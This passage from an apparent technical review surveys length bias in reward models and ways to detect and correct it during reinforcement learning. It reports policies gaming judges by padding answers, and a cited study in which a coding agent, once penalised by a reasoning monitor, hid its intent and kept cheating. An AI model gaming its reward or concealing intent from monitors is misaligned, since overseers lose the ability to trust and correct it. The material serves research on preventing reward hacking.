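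After an intervention, the sum restarts at 2 instead of zero. According to the documentation for the statistics software JMP, this head start has little effect on a healthy process but speeds up detection if the problem is still present. With $x = 1$, the next alarm would come after five checks instead of nine.

The rule detects only growth, so a developer would need a separate lower limit on length to catch a collapse like the one Plesner and colleagues saw.

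### When a monitor becomes a target

One objection is that a measure stops being useful once it steers training, a principle known as Goodhart's law. Wang and colleagues apply it both to measures that decide when training stops and to measures in the training objective, although the optimization pressure on the measure differs greatly between the two.

When a measure enters the reward, training reinforces every answer that scores well on it, including answers that fool it. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor read a coding agent's reasoning and caught the agent cheating. Once training penalised what the monitor found, the agent learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that, only in certain set-ups, the policy's rate of correct answers fell below half that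 of the original model. The study counts this as hacking the monitor. A policy penalised for text that a compression test can remove might similarly learn to pad its answers with specific but irrelevant facts.

Including a measure in the reward can still help. Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from InfoRM's reward. A low MOP was then weak evidence of success, because training had pushed the distance down directly. GPT-4's comparisons of the resulting Llama 2 policy with one trained without the penalty were better evidence. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy in 39.2% of comparisons and the other in 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts, the gap was smaller, at 28.2% to 24.2%.

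If a measure is used only to inform people or pause a run, the policy is not trained on it directly. Developers who keep the checkpoint with the best reading still apply some selection pressure, and will sometimes keep one with a problem the measure misses. But choosing one of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of information, whereas a reward acts on every answer the policy writes during training.

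Recalibration falls between these cases. The measure does not enter the reward directly, but people adjust the judge until the measure looks normal, and the policy then trains on the adjusted judge. Over many rounds, this could favour padding that the measure misses. A developer can guard against that by keeping one check that is used neither to trigger an intervention nor to recalibrate the judge, such as a regular blind comparison of the policy's recent and older answers by human readers.

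## Correcting the scores of a fixed reward model

The form of recalibration that needs the fewest resources leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores. The developer estimates how much of each score comes from the answer's length and subtracts that amount before computing advantages. This takes little computation and often no new labels, but it can also remove credit that longer answers deserve.

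### Post-hoc reward calibration

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, split the reward for an answer of length $L$ into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(L)$$

Here $q$ is the reward that the model would give without length bias, and the bias $b$ depends only on length. Nobody can observe either part directly, so the method estimates $b$ from the average score at each length. This assumes that average quality is the same at every length, that the data contain enough answers of similar length, and that the bias changes gradually with length.

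The local-average version subtracts the mean score of all answers whose length is within a distance $d$ of $L$:

$$\hat q(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathrm{mean}\{r_j : |L_j - L| < d\}$$

If $d$ is small, the mean rests on few answers and is noisy. If $d$ is large, it mixes lengths with different biases.

The second version, locally weighted regression, is less sensitive to this choice. For each length $L$, it takes a fixed fraction of the data with the closest lengths and fits a straight line to their scores, with weights

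$$w_j = \left(1 - \left(\frac{|L_j - L|}{h}\right)^3\right)^3$$

where $h$ is the distance to the farthest answer in that fraction. An answer halfway to $h$ has a weight of 0.67, and one 90% of the way has a weight of 0.02. The line's value at $L$ is the estimated bias. The procedure then refits several times, giving less weight to answers with unusual scores. Each fit is a straight line, but the estimates for different lengths can together form a curve. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one CPU.

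Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, and the calibration data give the average score at each length:

| Answer | Length (tokens) | Score | Average at that length | Corrected score | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.00 |
| B | 400 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.07 |
| C | 600 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.28 | −1.60 |
| D | 800 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.39 | 0.53 |

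Before the correction, training reinforces the longest answer most. After the correction, it reinforces B most, and the pressure on length, $\sum A_i L_i$, falls from 777 to −107.

The correction also brings the scores closer together, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies any errors in the estimate. If the estimated average for D were 1.6 instead of 1.7, its advantage would be 0.86 instead of 0.53.

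### Results across reward models

Huang and colleagues calibrated 33 scalar reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers in which one is known to be better. Locally weighted regression raised their average score on the benchmark by 2.93 points, or 3.11 when combined with a fixed length penalty. It lowered the scores of five models, by about one point at most. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.209 with the fixed penalty alone, 0.039 with local averages and 0.023 with regression.

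RewardBench is a favourable test for this method because the shorter answer is better in 60% of its pairs, so any method that lowers the scores of long answers should improve results somewhat. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated bias, which replaces the preference for long answers with a preference for short ones.

The researchers also used calibrated scores to choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Across four combinations of policy and reward model, calibration raised the length-adjusted win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 6.8 to 9.6 points and made answers 15% to 24% shorter than with uncalibrated scores. Because DPO learns from a fixed set of preferences, the policies could not find and exploit errors in the corrected scores, as policies can in online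 reinforcement learning.

### Correlations within a prompt

The near-zero correlations come from pooling answers to different prompts, whereas GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration on five scalar reward models, each used to choose the best of 64 answers. Calibration cut the average strength of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average strength within prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.12. One model went from slightly favoring longer answers (0.09) to more clearly favoring shorter ones (−0.23). On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

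A length curve fitted to scores pooled across prompts can reflect differences between the prompts rather than effects of length. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) explains that standard preference training lets a scalar reward model add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. If essay prompts have high constants, long answers will have high average scores even if length doesn't affect the model's scores. A developer using GRPO should probably fit the length curve together with a separate constant for each prompt, though none of these studies tested this.

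Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal representation of each answer, removing the direction that separates wordy answers from concise ones before the model computed its score. This reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation to 0.04 and raised GSM8K accuracy to 62.8%. The method doesn't transfer directly to a GenRM, whose verdict comes from generated text rather than a single internal vector.

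They also found that several recent reward models penalised wordy answers. Subtracting a standard length penalty from these models' scores would make the bias worse.

### Bias fitting

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network to learn how the bias varies with answer length. The network receives only an answer's length and is trained to make its output correlate as strongly as possible with the reward. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

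A constant penalty per token fits such a curve badly. If the bias grows by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and then stops growing, a 500-token answer has a bias of 1, but a penalty of 0.01 per token would subtract 5.

Their method, FiMi-RM, uses the curve to retrain a scalar reward model rather than only correct fixed scores. The reward model learns to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. Training alternates between the reward model and the curve every eight steps, so the curve follows changes in the bias.

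| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | Standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The retrained models were about as accurate overall as before, and their accuracy differed much less between the two kinds of pairs. When they chose the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate against the starting policy rose from 68.3% to 72.6% with Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% with Gemma. Policies trained with DPO improved by 3.6 and 2.1 points and wrote answers about 30% shorter. Zhao and colleagues did not test online reinforcement learning or compare FiMi-RM with locally weighted regression. That method can also fit a curve, so the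 extra network may be unnecessary.

A developer could subtract the fitted curve from a fixed reward model's scores, but would first have to rescale the curve. The network learns only to correlate with the reward, so its output may have the wrong scale or sign.

### When longer answers are better

Post-hoc calibration treats the whole relationship between length and average score as bias. Suppose a judge gives these average scores:

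| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct | Average of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.80 | 0.30 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Long | 0.90 | 0.40 | 70% | 0.75 |

Long answers score 0.25 higher than short ones on average. Of this, 0.10 comes from the judge's length bias, which is the same for correct and wrong answers, and 0.15 comes from long answers being correct more often. Local averaging would remove the full 0.25, so a correct long answer would score 0.15 below a correct short one. Training would then discourage the longer reasoning that made the answers correct.

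*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by estimating the bias separately for correct and wrong answers. The reward came from a frozen critic, a scalar model trained to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct. Long solutions were wrong more often, so some of their lower scores were justified. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length still had a correlation of −0.43.

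The researchers collected 512 on-policy samples with known correctness and divided them into ten groups by length. For each group, they took the average score of its correct solutions and subtracted the average for all correct solutions. They did the same for wrong solutions, then averaged the two differences. Subtracting this result from each score in the group removes the effect of length while keeping the gap between correct and wrong solutions. For essays, ratings from people or a held-out judge would have to replace correctness.

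### Adaptive mitigation

The right length also depends on the request. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, propose adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), which computes the reward as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

The quality score $q$ is trained to be uncorrelated with length, and the length score $\ell$ to be strongly correlated with it. The weight $p$ depends only on the prompt, so the model can give more credit for length when a user asks for a detailed explanation than when they ask for a date. One scalar reward model produces all three, and it has to be trained for this purpose.

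Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with two methods that treat all prompts alike. One balances the training data by length. The other, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score. The comparison used human preferences between answers to open-ended questions.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer | Average length after PPO (tokens) |
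|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

The uniform methods lost three to four points of accuracy, while ALBM gained one. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy in 37% of comparisons and the standard policy in 28%. A bias towards length cannot easily explain this result, because the ALBM policy wrote shorter answers. With balanced data, the debiased policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%.

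Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if people preferred the longer answer, regardless of what the prompt requested. Any model that relies less on length will tend to make more errors on those pairs and fewer on the others. Overall accuracy is therefore better evidence, and ALBM's advantage on that measure was inconsistent. With two other base models, ALBM was slightly less accurate than the standard reward model, though more accurate than the uniform methods.

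With a fixed reward model, a developer could approximate ALBM by multiplying the estimated bias by a strength that depends on the type of request. Huang and colleagues showed that a single strength setting can smoothly adjust the correction, but they did not vary it by prompt. Requests for a specific length, such as 1,000 words, need separate treatment. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, 2026) handles them by retraining the reward model.

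### Applying corrections to generative judges

Most of this evidence comes from scalar reward models, but Huang and colleagues also tested one generative judge, GPT-4, which compared pairs of answers. They converted its probability $p$ of preferring an answer into a margin, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and estimated how the margin changed with the difference in length. The corrected rankings of language models agreed with human votes about as well as those from an existing correction designed for the same benchmark. However, the margin carries little information for a GenRM that reasons before giving its verdict, because $p$ is then close to 0 or 1.

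For judges that give numerical scores, a developer can use human ratings to separate quality from bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' scores still correlated positively with length after accounting for human scores of the same answers. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) used a modest set of labelled examples to learn how to convert a judge's scores into estimated human ratings. Such a conversion can correct length bias only if length is also an input. Otherwise, two answers with the same judge score will get the same estimated rating, whatever their lengths.

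A correction fitted for one task may be wrong for another. *LUCID* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini underrated long steps when checking reasoning, with the strongest bias on computation steps and the weakest on steps that set up the problem.

If a judge compares each answer with a reference and returns only −1, 0 or 1, a developer could correct the average verdict at each length ratio. The following method is an inference from the studies above, and none of them tested it. The developer first collects comparisons in which people or a held-out judge consider the two answers equally good, then groups them by $\rho$, the answer's length divided by the reference's. If $m(\rho)$ is the training judge's average verdict in a group, the corrected reward for a verdict $v$ is

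$$r' = v - \big[m(\rho) - m(1)\big]$$

For example:

| Length ratio | Average verdict on equally good answers | Reward for a win | Reward for a tie | Reward for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 1.25 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Above 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

The correction is right only on average. If the judge wrongly prefers a padded two-page complaint letter to its four-sentence reference, the letter still scores 0.6 after correction, while an equally good short letter that ties scores 0. A long letter that deserves to win also scores 0.6. The estimates also need a fair amount of data. If wins, ties and losses are equally common, the standard error of an average verdict is 0.16 with 25 comparisons and 0.04 with 400.

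The corrected reward also varies with length in finer steps than the original verdict, which may give the policy something new to exploit. Li and colleagues saw this when they subtracted the estimated bias from their critic's score and used the continuous result as the reward. Accuracy on AIME 2026 peaked at 29.2%, compared with 25.0% for training on true correctness, but then declined, while answers grew longer or shorter depending on the strength of the correction. They prevented this by converting each corrected score to pass or fail, so that a solution above the threshold gained nothing from a higher score. With this change, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value over three runs of more than 300 steps.

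A developer could do something similar with a GenRM by asking for eight verdicts, averaging them, subtracting the correction and rounding the result to −1, 0 or 1. An average of 0.5 with a correction of 0.4 would leave 0.1, which rounds to 0, a tie. If the software exposes the GenRM's scores for the possible verdicts, the developer could instead adjust those scores before choosing a verdict. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) used such fixed adjustments to recover useful answers from a model that had labelled 999 of 1,000 logic questions "unknown", although the study was correcting a preference for one label rather than a length bias.

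Another option is to remove most of the length difference before the judge compares the answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for evaluation by comparing answers with references of similar length. In training, a developer could keep several references for each prompt and compare each answer with the one closest in length. The references would need to be equally good, or the policy could gain reward by matching the length of the weakest one.

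### Refitting on recent answers

A correction may not hold for answers unlike those used to fit it. If those answers had between 200 and 800 tokens and the policy now writes 1,300, the developer has to guess how large the bias is at that length. Like the within-prompt slope, the correction also becomes outdated when padding replaces useful detail in long answers.

Li and colleagues fitted their correction and threshold once and kept them for the whole run. At the start, the share of solutions that passed was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points above the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points. The critic still ranked correct solutions above wrong ones about as well as before, so most of the increase came from the fixed threshold, which a developer could have updated without retraining the critic.

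Refitting takes little extra work because training already produces lengths and scores for recent on-policy samples. Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred data points were enough for an effective calibration. Distinguishing length bias from real differences in quality takes more work, since someone has to label a sample of the new answers or have a held-out judge rate them. If recent samples contain too few short answers, the developer can prompt the policy for concise versions.

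Refitting the length correction cannot fix a judge that no longer scores good answers above bad ones of the same length. Any correction based only on length changes the scores of two 800-token answers to the same prompt by the same amount, so if the judge scores the worse one higher, the developer has to change the judge.

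## Updating the reward model during the run

Changes to the judge range from editing its instructions, which can take minutes, to retraining its weights. Larger changes can correct more, but they affect more of the judge's behaviour and need more testing before the policy trains on the new scores.

### What can change in a generative reward model

Changing the judge's instructions or rubric is the lightest option, since the change takes effect with the next batch and is easy to undo. The developer could ask the judge to state what each paragraph adds before giving a verdict, or add a criterion that padded responses would fail, such as "contains nothing the reader could skip". Criteria of this kind carried little weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. New instructions will not help much if the judge cannot recognise padding.

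*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested a related change, in which penalties added to a preference reward model's score evolved during training. The tasks were clinical counselling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while response quality, measured on separate benchmarks, began to fall. With the penalties, quality improved for much longer and finished above the other run's peak.

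If the GenRM compares each answer with a reference, the developer can also replace the reference. When nearly all of the policy's letters beat an old reference, they all receive a reward of 1 and the policy learns nothing from them. A better reference makes the verdicts differ again. But a judge that favours length will still favour a padded letter over a concise reference, so replacing the reference can only supplement the other changes.

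The most involved change is to retrain the judge on new data. *CineEvolve* (2026), a system for generating video, retrains a generative critic that looks for defects in storyboards. After each round of policy training, the updated policy produces new storyboards and an outside teacher model labels their defects. These examples enter a fixed-size training pool, so the critic learns from the policy's latest mistakes.

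Reinforcement learning can also update a judge's weights. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a critic writes several critiques of one answer, and the policy revises the answer once for each critique. Critiques that lead to better revisions receive higher rewards, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the critic. This critic guides revisions but does not supply the policy's reward. A developer could presumably train a GenRM similarly, by having it write several judgements of a labelled pair and rewarding those that reach the correct verdict.

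Updating the reward model's weights can change every judgement it makes. MiniMax used its GenRM both to compare essays with references and to grade factual answers against known ones. If both tasks use the same weights, an update that corrects length bias on essays could make the model worse at grading factual answers.

### Building corrective pairs from the policy's answers

Corrective data for the judge should include the kind of padding that the policy has learned to write. The developer can take recent on-policy samples and rewrite them once with the same content at a different length, and once with different content at the same length.

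Suppose the policy writes a two-page letter asking a landlord to repair the heating within 14 days. It could yield these pairs:

| Pair | First letter | Second letter | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, different length | The original two pages | Four sentences making the same request | Tie |
| Same length, different content | The original two pages | Two pages that leave out the deadline | First is better |
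| Longer letter deserves to win | Two pages with a list of the damage that the landlord needs | Four sentences without the list | First is better |

The first pair trains the judge not to reward extra words alone. If the developer instead always labelled the four-sentence letter as better, the judge could learn to favour short answers in general. The second pair trains it to keep judging by content. The third pair, an inferred addition, is meant to stop the judge from learning that length never matters.

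The labels must come from a source other than the judge being retrained. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) makes this point about agents that learn their own reward model from the rewards they observe. If those rewards contain an exploitable bonus and nothing filters the agent's experience, a reward model that keeps learning will fit the bonus. Retraining a GenRM on its own verdicts could likewise strengthen its bias toward padding. People or a held-out judge should therefore label the pairs, or at least check a sample of them.

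### A study of counterfactual pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built such pairs on a large scale for scalar reward models. They retrained the models before reinforcement learning, using answers from an existing dataset, so they did not test updating a reward model during a run.

The researchers started with 699,000 labelled pairs and sorted answers into five length groups, from under 41 tokens to over 377. They kept pairs whose preferred answer was in the longer group, dropped those with the most extreme differences, and sampled 50,000 of the rest. GPT-4o-mini then wrote about 474,000 rewrites that changed only the length, by adding or removing filler, repetition and redundant phrases, paraphrasing, or changing the format. It wrote about 471,000 more that changed only the content, by removing details, substituting facts or replacing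 figurative expressions with literal ones, among other edits.

A small classifier checked whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended, and about 99% passed. This check is weaker than it looks because the classifier was trained on the same rewrites, with labels that assumed each rewrite had worked.

Kim and colleagues next looked for preferences that depended on length. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer $A$ to a short answer $B$. They replaced $A$ with $A'$, a version with the same content and about the same length as $B$, and checked whether the model now preferred $B$. The flip ratio for a pair is

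$$F = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the preference reversed}}{\text{all comparisons with rewritten answers}}$$

A pair counted as length-biased if $F$ exceeded 0.5. By this measure, 47% of 49,861 pairs were biased. Most ratios were close to 0 or 1, so the exact threshold made little difference.

For each biased pair, the new training data included $B$ as the winner over $A'$, and the original $A$ as the winner over a version of the same length with worse content. This gave 412,286 training examples. The labels favouring $B$ over $A'$ are questionable. The original label had favoured the longer answer in every sampled pair, so where the reward model had also favoured it, the new label reversed the original one based on the model's own scores. If $A$ was better, or lost something useful when GPT-4o-mini shortened it, the new label was wrong.

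The comparison included ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. ODIN has two output layers, or heads, that score quality and length separately, and only the quality head supplies the reward. Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on the same 3-billion-parameter language model as their own reward models.

| Reward model | RewardBench average | RewardBench chat | Pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer |
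|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.6% | 71.8% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 49.9% | 46.3% |
| Baseline retrained with LoRA | 49.7% | 73.2% | 24.8% |
| Baseline, all weights retrained | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.3% |
| Base language model trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 46.6% | 50.8% |

All the figures are accuracies, and guessing would score about 50%. In the last column, the baseline chose the longer answer three times out of four. Retraining all its weights removed this preference but left it no better than guessing. Its accuracy on chat also fell from 72% to 49%, which may indicate overcorrection if some of the better chat answers were longer. Overcorrection would not show in the last column, because a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on it.

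LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, had no effect on the bias. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial retraining. The pairs themselves suggest another explanation. Write the score as quality plus a length bias, $r = q + b(L)$. The difference between the two answers in a training pair is then

$$r(A') - r(B) = q(A') - q(B) + \big[b(L_{A'}) - b(L_B)\big]$$

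The two answers have about the same length, so the term in brackets is close to zero whatever the bias is. The same holds for the pairs with degraded content, so training put almost no direct pressure on $b$. Retraining all the weights may have removed the bias by overwriting much of what the model had learned, which would also fit the drop in chat accuracy.

If this explanation is right, the training data should include direct comparisons between long and short versions of the same content. For a scalar model, one could add a term to the loss that pulls their scores together:

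$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y^-)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r(y^{\text{long}})-r(y^{\text{short}})\big)^2$$

Here $y^-$ is a version of $y$ with worse content and the same length, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. For a GenRM, labelling the long and short versions as a tie would serve the same purpose. Kim and colleagues did not test either approach.

The policies did better than expected from the reward models' accuracy. After PPO training with the baseline reward model, the policy won 28.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons with Llama-2-7B-chat, or 19.0% after adjusting for length. The policies trained with the two fully trained counterfactual models won 30.7% and 32.6%, or 36.1% and 37.2% after the adjustment, and their answers were a little over half as long. The policies ranked in the same order in comparisons with two newer Llama models. The ODIN policy won only 11.3%,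 but Kim and colleagues trained it with different software and settings.

However, the baseline policy's answers were, on average, almost exactly as long after PPO as before it. The experiment is therefore evidence that corrected rewards can make a wordy policy more concise, but it doesn't directly show whether they can stop a policy from exploiting length.

### Frozen and updated rewards

Three other studies compared a frozen reward with one that kept changing while the policy trained. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that received the question, the known answer and the policy's solution. In each training step, the reward model scored 16 solutions per problem for a GRPO update to the policy. The reward model was then updated on a pair of solutions to each problem.

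The labels for the pairs were reliable and required no human work. The better solution in each pair was one that a rule-based checker had accepted. In a test, the checker accepted only 63% of correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct. To produce the worse solution, a language model rewrote the accepted one to end in a wrong answer, and the checker verified that it was wrong.

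With the frozen reward model, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. Accuracy was down to 29.7% by the final evaluation. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.1%. A smaller Llama policy showed the same pattern. Using the rule-based checker directly as the reward gave 57.6% on MATH500, so updating the reward model prevented a collapse but improved little on using the checker alone.

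The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test was 89.4% before training and stayed close to 89.7% throughout the updates, so an offline test would have shown almost no difference between the reward that failed and the one that worked. MiniMax also found that offline evaluation did not reliably predict trouble.

Cooper's reward model is a scalar classifier that produces no written judgement. It works only where a known answer exists, and a GenRM for essays would lack the checker that supplied Cooper's labels. Hong and colleagues do not report how the policy fooled the frozen reward model or whether the policy's solutions grew longer.

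Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, examined length directly. Their method, PARED, learns a reward from example answers, which GPT-5.1 wrote for adult and child audiences. It describes each answer by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five topic proportions, and length. A logistic regression then learns to tell the examples from the policy's answers:

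$$r = \log \sigma\big(w^\top P_2(\phi) + b\big)$$

$\phi$ holds the eight numbers, $P_2$ adds their squares and products, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights. Answers that more closely resemble an example get a higher reward.

The researchers trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy that had already learned to imitate the examples. They kept the reward frozen for one copy, and for the other they refitted the reward's regression on recent answers with every batch.

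| | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, start to end (tokens) | 574 to 1,480 | 553 to 648 |
| Distance from example lengths, adult audience | 0.463 | 0.085 |
| Distance from example lengths, child audience | 0.482 | 0.065 |

The distance is the average shift needed to make the policy's answer lengths match those of the examples, in units of 2,048 tokens. The frozen values correspond to about 950 and 990 tokens, and the refitted ones to about 170 and 130. Under the frozen reward, the policy's answers outscored the examples more than 90% of the time, although the examples defined what the reward was supposed to encourage. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the policy trained with the refitted reward in 84.2% of direct comparisons, excluding ties.

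The benefit of refitting depended on whether the policy had first learned to imitate the examples. When it had not, its outputs stayed close to the examples in length under either reward, and the refitted version won 53.4% of comparisons, which is too close to half to count as a difference. Removing length from the eight numbers also made the two rewards perform about equally well.

PARED is further from a GenRM than Cooper is. Its reward is a regression with length as an explicit input, so the researchers could read the length weight, refit it with almost no compute, or delete it. A GenRM processes the whole answer, and no single weight encodes its preference for length. PARED also needs no separate labeling, because each label only records whether an answer came from GPT-5.1 or from the policy.

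*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar failure. A student policy learned to imitate a teacher, and its reward was the score from a discriminator trained to tell the two models' answers apart. With the discriminator frozen, the student began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps. Training remained stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was trained alongside the student. Here too, the reward model outputs a score without a written judgement.

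The labels for each updated reward came from a checker, a set of examples or a teacher, none of which the policy could easily influence. Wang and colleagues warn that without such a source, a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. Updating a GenRM with labels from another model that is also biased toward long answers could cause this.

These experiments also updated the reward from early in training. MiniMax's loop changes the judge only after monitoring has found a problem. By then the policy has already learned to pad its responses, which may make the repair harder.

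### Refreshing the reward model over several rounds

The closest evidence on late repairs comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new scalar reward model, and trained the policy on it with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter model stood in for human raters. It labelled about 1,000 instructions per round and measured the policy's true quality.

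Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest only, a sample of fixed size from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best; the sample was slightly better than the newest data |
| Reward models | Newest only, the average of all scores, the lowest score, or averaged weights | Combining 70-million-parameter models gave no clear gain over the newest |
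| Policy | Continue from the latest, move partway back, or restart from the original | Restarting was the most robust |

Keeping all the data also meant training on up to four times as much. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the newest data alone, so much of the benefit probably came from the amount of data rather than from the older answers themselves. By the fourth round, averaging the scores of 160-million-parameter reward models, or taking the lowest score, gave results close to those from pooling the data.

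A policy that continued from its latest version could not recover from overoptimising in the second round, even with a new reward model. Its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Moving the policy's weights partway back towards an earlier version helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and every method still overoptimised to some extent.

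The study used small scalar reward models and simulated raters, and it did not measure length. Its results still suggest that correcting the judge alone may not repair a policy that has gone far wrong.

Other recipes also mix old and new answers. PARED splits the weight in each refit equally between its initial data and answers from the last 30 steps, with the newest answers weighted most. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps a student's past answers to train the discriminator, while the student learns only from fresh ones. Old pairs would help a GenRM keep judging ordinary answers well, and new pairs would cover the policy's latest padding.

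### Handing over to the changed judge

None of these studies tested a procedure for replacing a GenRM during a run. The steps below are inferences from their results and from how GRPO works, except where a source is named.

The developer should first test the new judge on old samples, to check whether it has lost any earlier skill, and on new samples, to check whether it handles the padding that prompted the update. Neither set should contain pairs from the corrective training data. Hong and colleagues tracked their reward model's accuracy throughout training, but only on a fixed test set.

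It also helps to report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter answer is better. Suppose the old judge is right on 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. A new judge that is right on 50% of the first group and 90% of the second has the same 70% average but the opposite bias. One that is right on 72% of each group has corrected the bias without reversing it.

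Next, the developer can have both judges score the same answers and compare the scores. GRPO normalises rewards within each group, so a uniform shift or stretch of the scores has no effect by itself, but it matters when the recipe adds another term to the reward. If the new judge's scores are half as spread out, a fixed penalty counts for twice as much.

A GenRM that returns −1, 0 or 1 may call too many ties if it is trained on many tie labels. If it calls a tie 90% of the time and the verdicts are independent, 43% of eight-answer groups will consist entirely of ties, and the policy will learn nothing from them. If it calls a tie half the time, the figure is 0.4%.

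Stored answers need new scores from the updated judge before training uses them. Some systems generate answers and update the policy at the same time, so a group may contain scores from both the old and new judges. Suppose four letters are equally good, the old judge gave two of them 1.0, and the stricter new judge gave the others 0.5. Their advantages would be 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the policy would learn from a difference caused only by the change of judge. The monitor's baseline needs new scores for the same reason. With PPO, the value model, which predicts rewards, will also need time to adjust.

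The developer must then decide whether to keep the current policy or return to an earlier checkpoint. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest going back if the policy has changed a great deal. A simple test is to measure how often it still writes concise answers, because GRPO can reinforce a concise answer only if one appears in the group. If 10% of the policy's answers are concise, a group of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% are, the chance is 15%, and the policy will unlearn the padding slowly. Rolling back loses the progress made since the checkpoint, including any real improvement in mathematics or code.

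After training resumes, answers may become too short. One warning sign is that the within-prompt slope of reward on length turns negative even though longer answers are no worse. Another is that answers get shorter while a held-out judge rates them less complete. The old judge can keep scoring a sample of answers for a while, without affecting the reward, to show where it and the new judge disagree. People should read some of those disagreements, especially those where the new judge gives the higher score to a short answer that omits something the user asked for.

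## Value clipping and reward normalisation

After a developer corrects or retrains a judge, its scores pass through several numerical steps before they change the policy. MiniMax used two of these, value clipping and normalisation, alongside its monitoring loop. Such steps mostly change how strongly the judge's preferences affect training, rather than the preferences themselves. Normalisation can give a trivial preference for length as much influence as a large difference in quality.

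### Three operations called clipping

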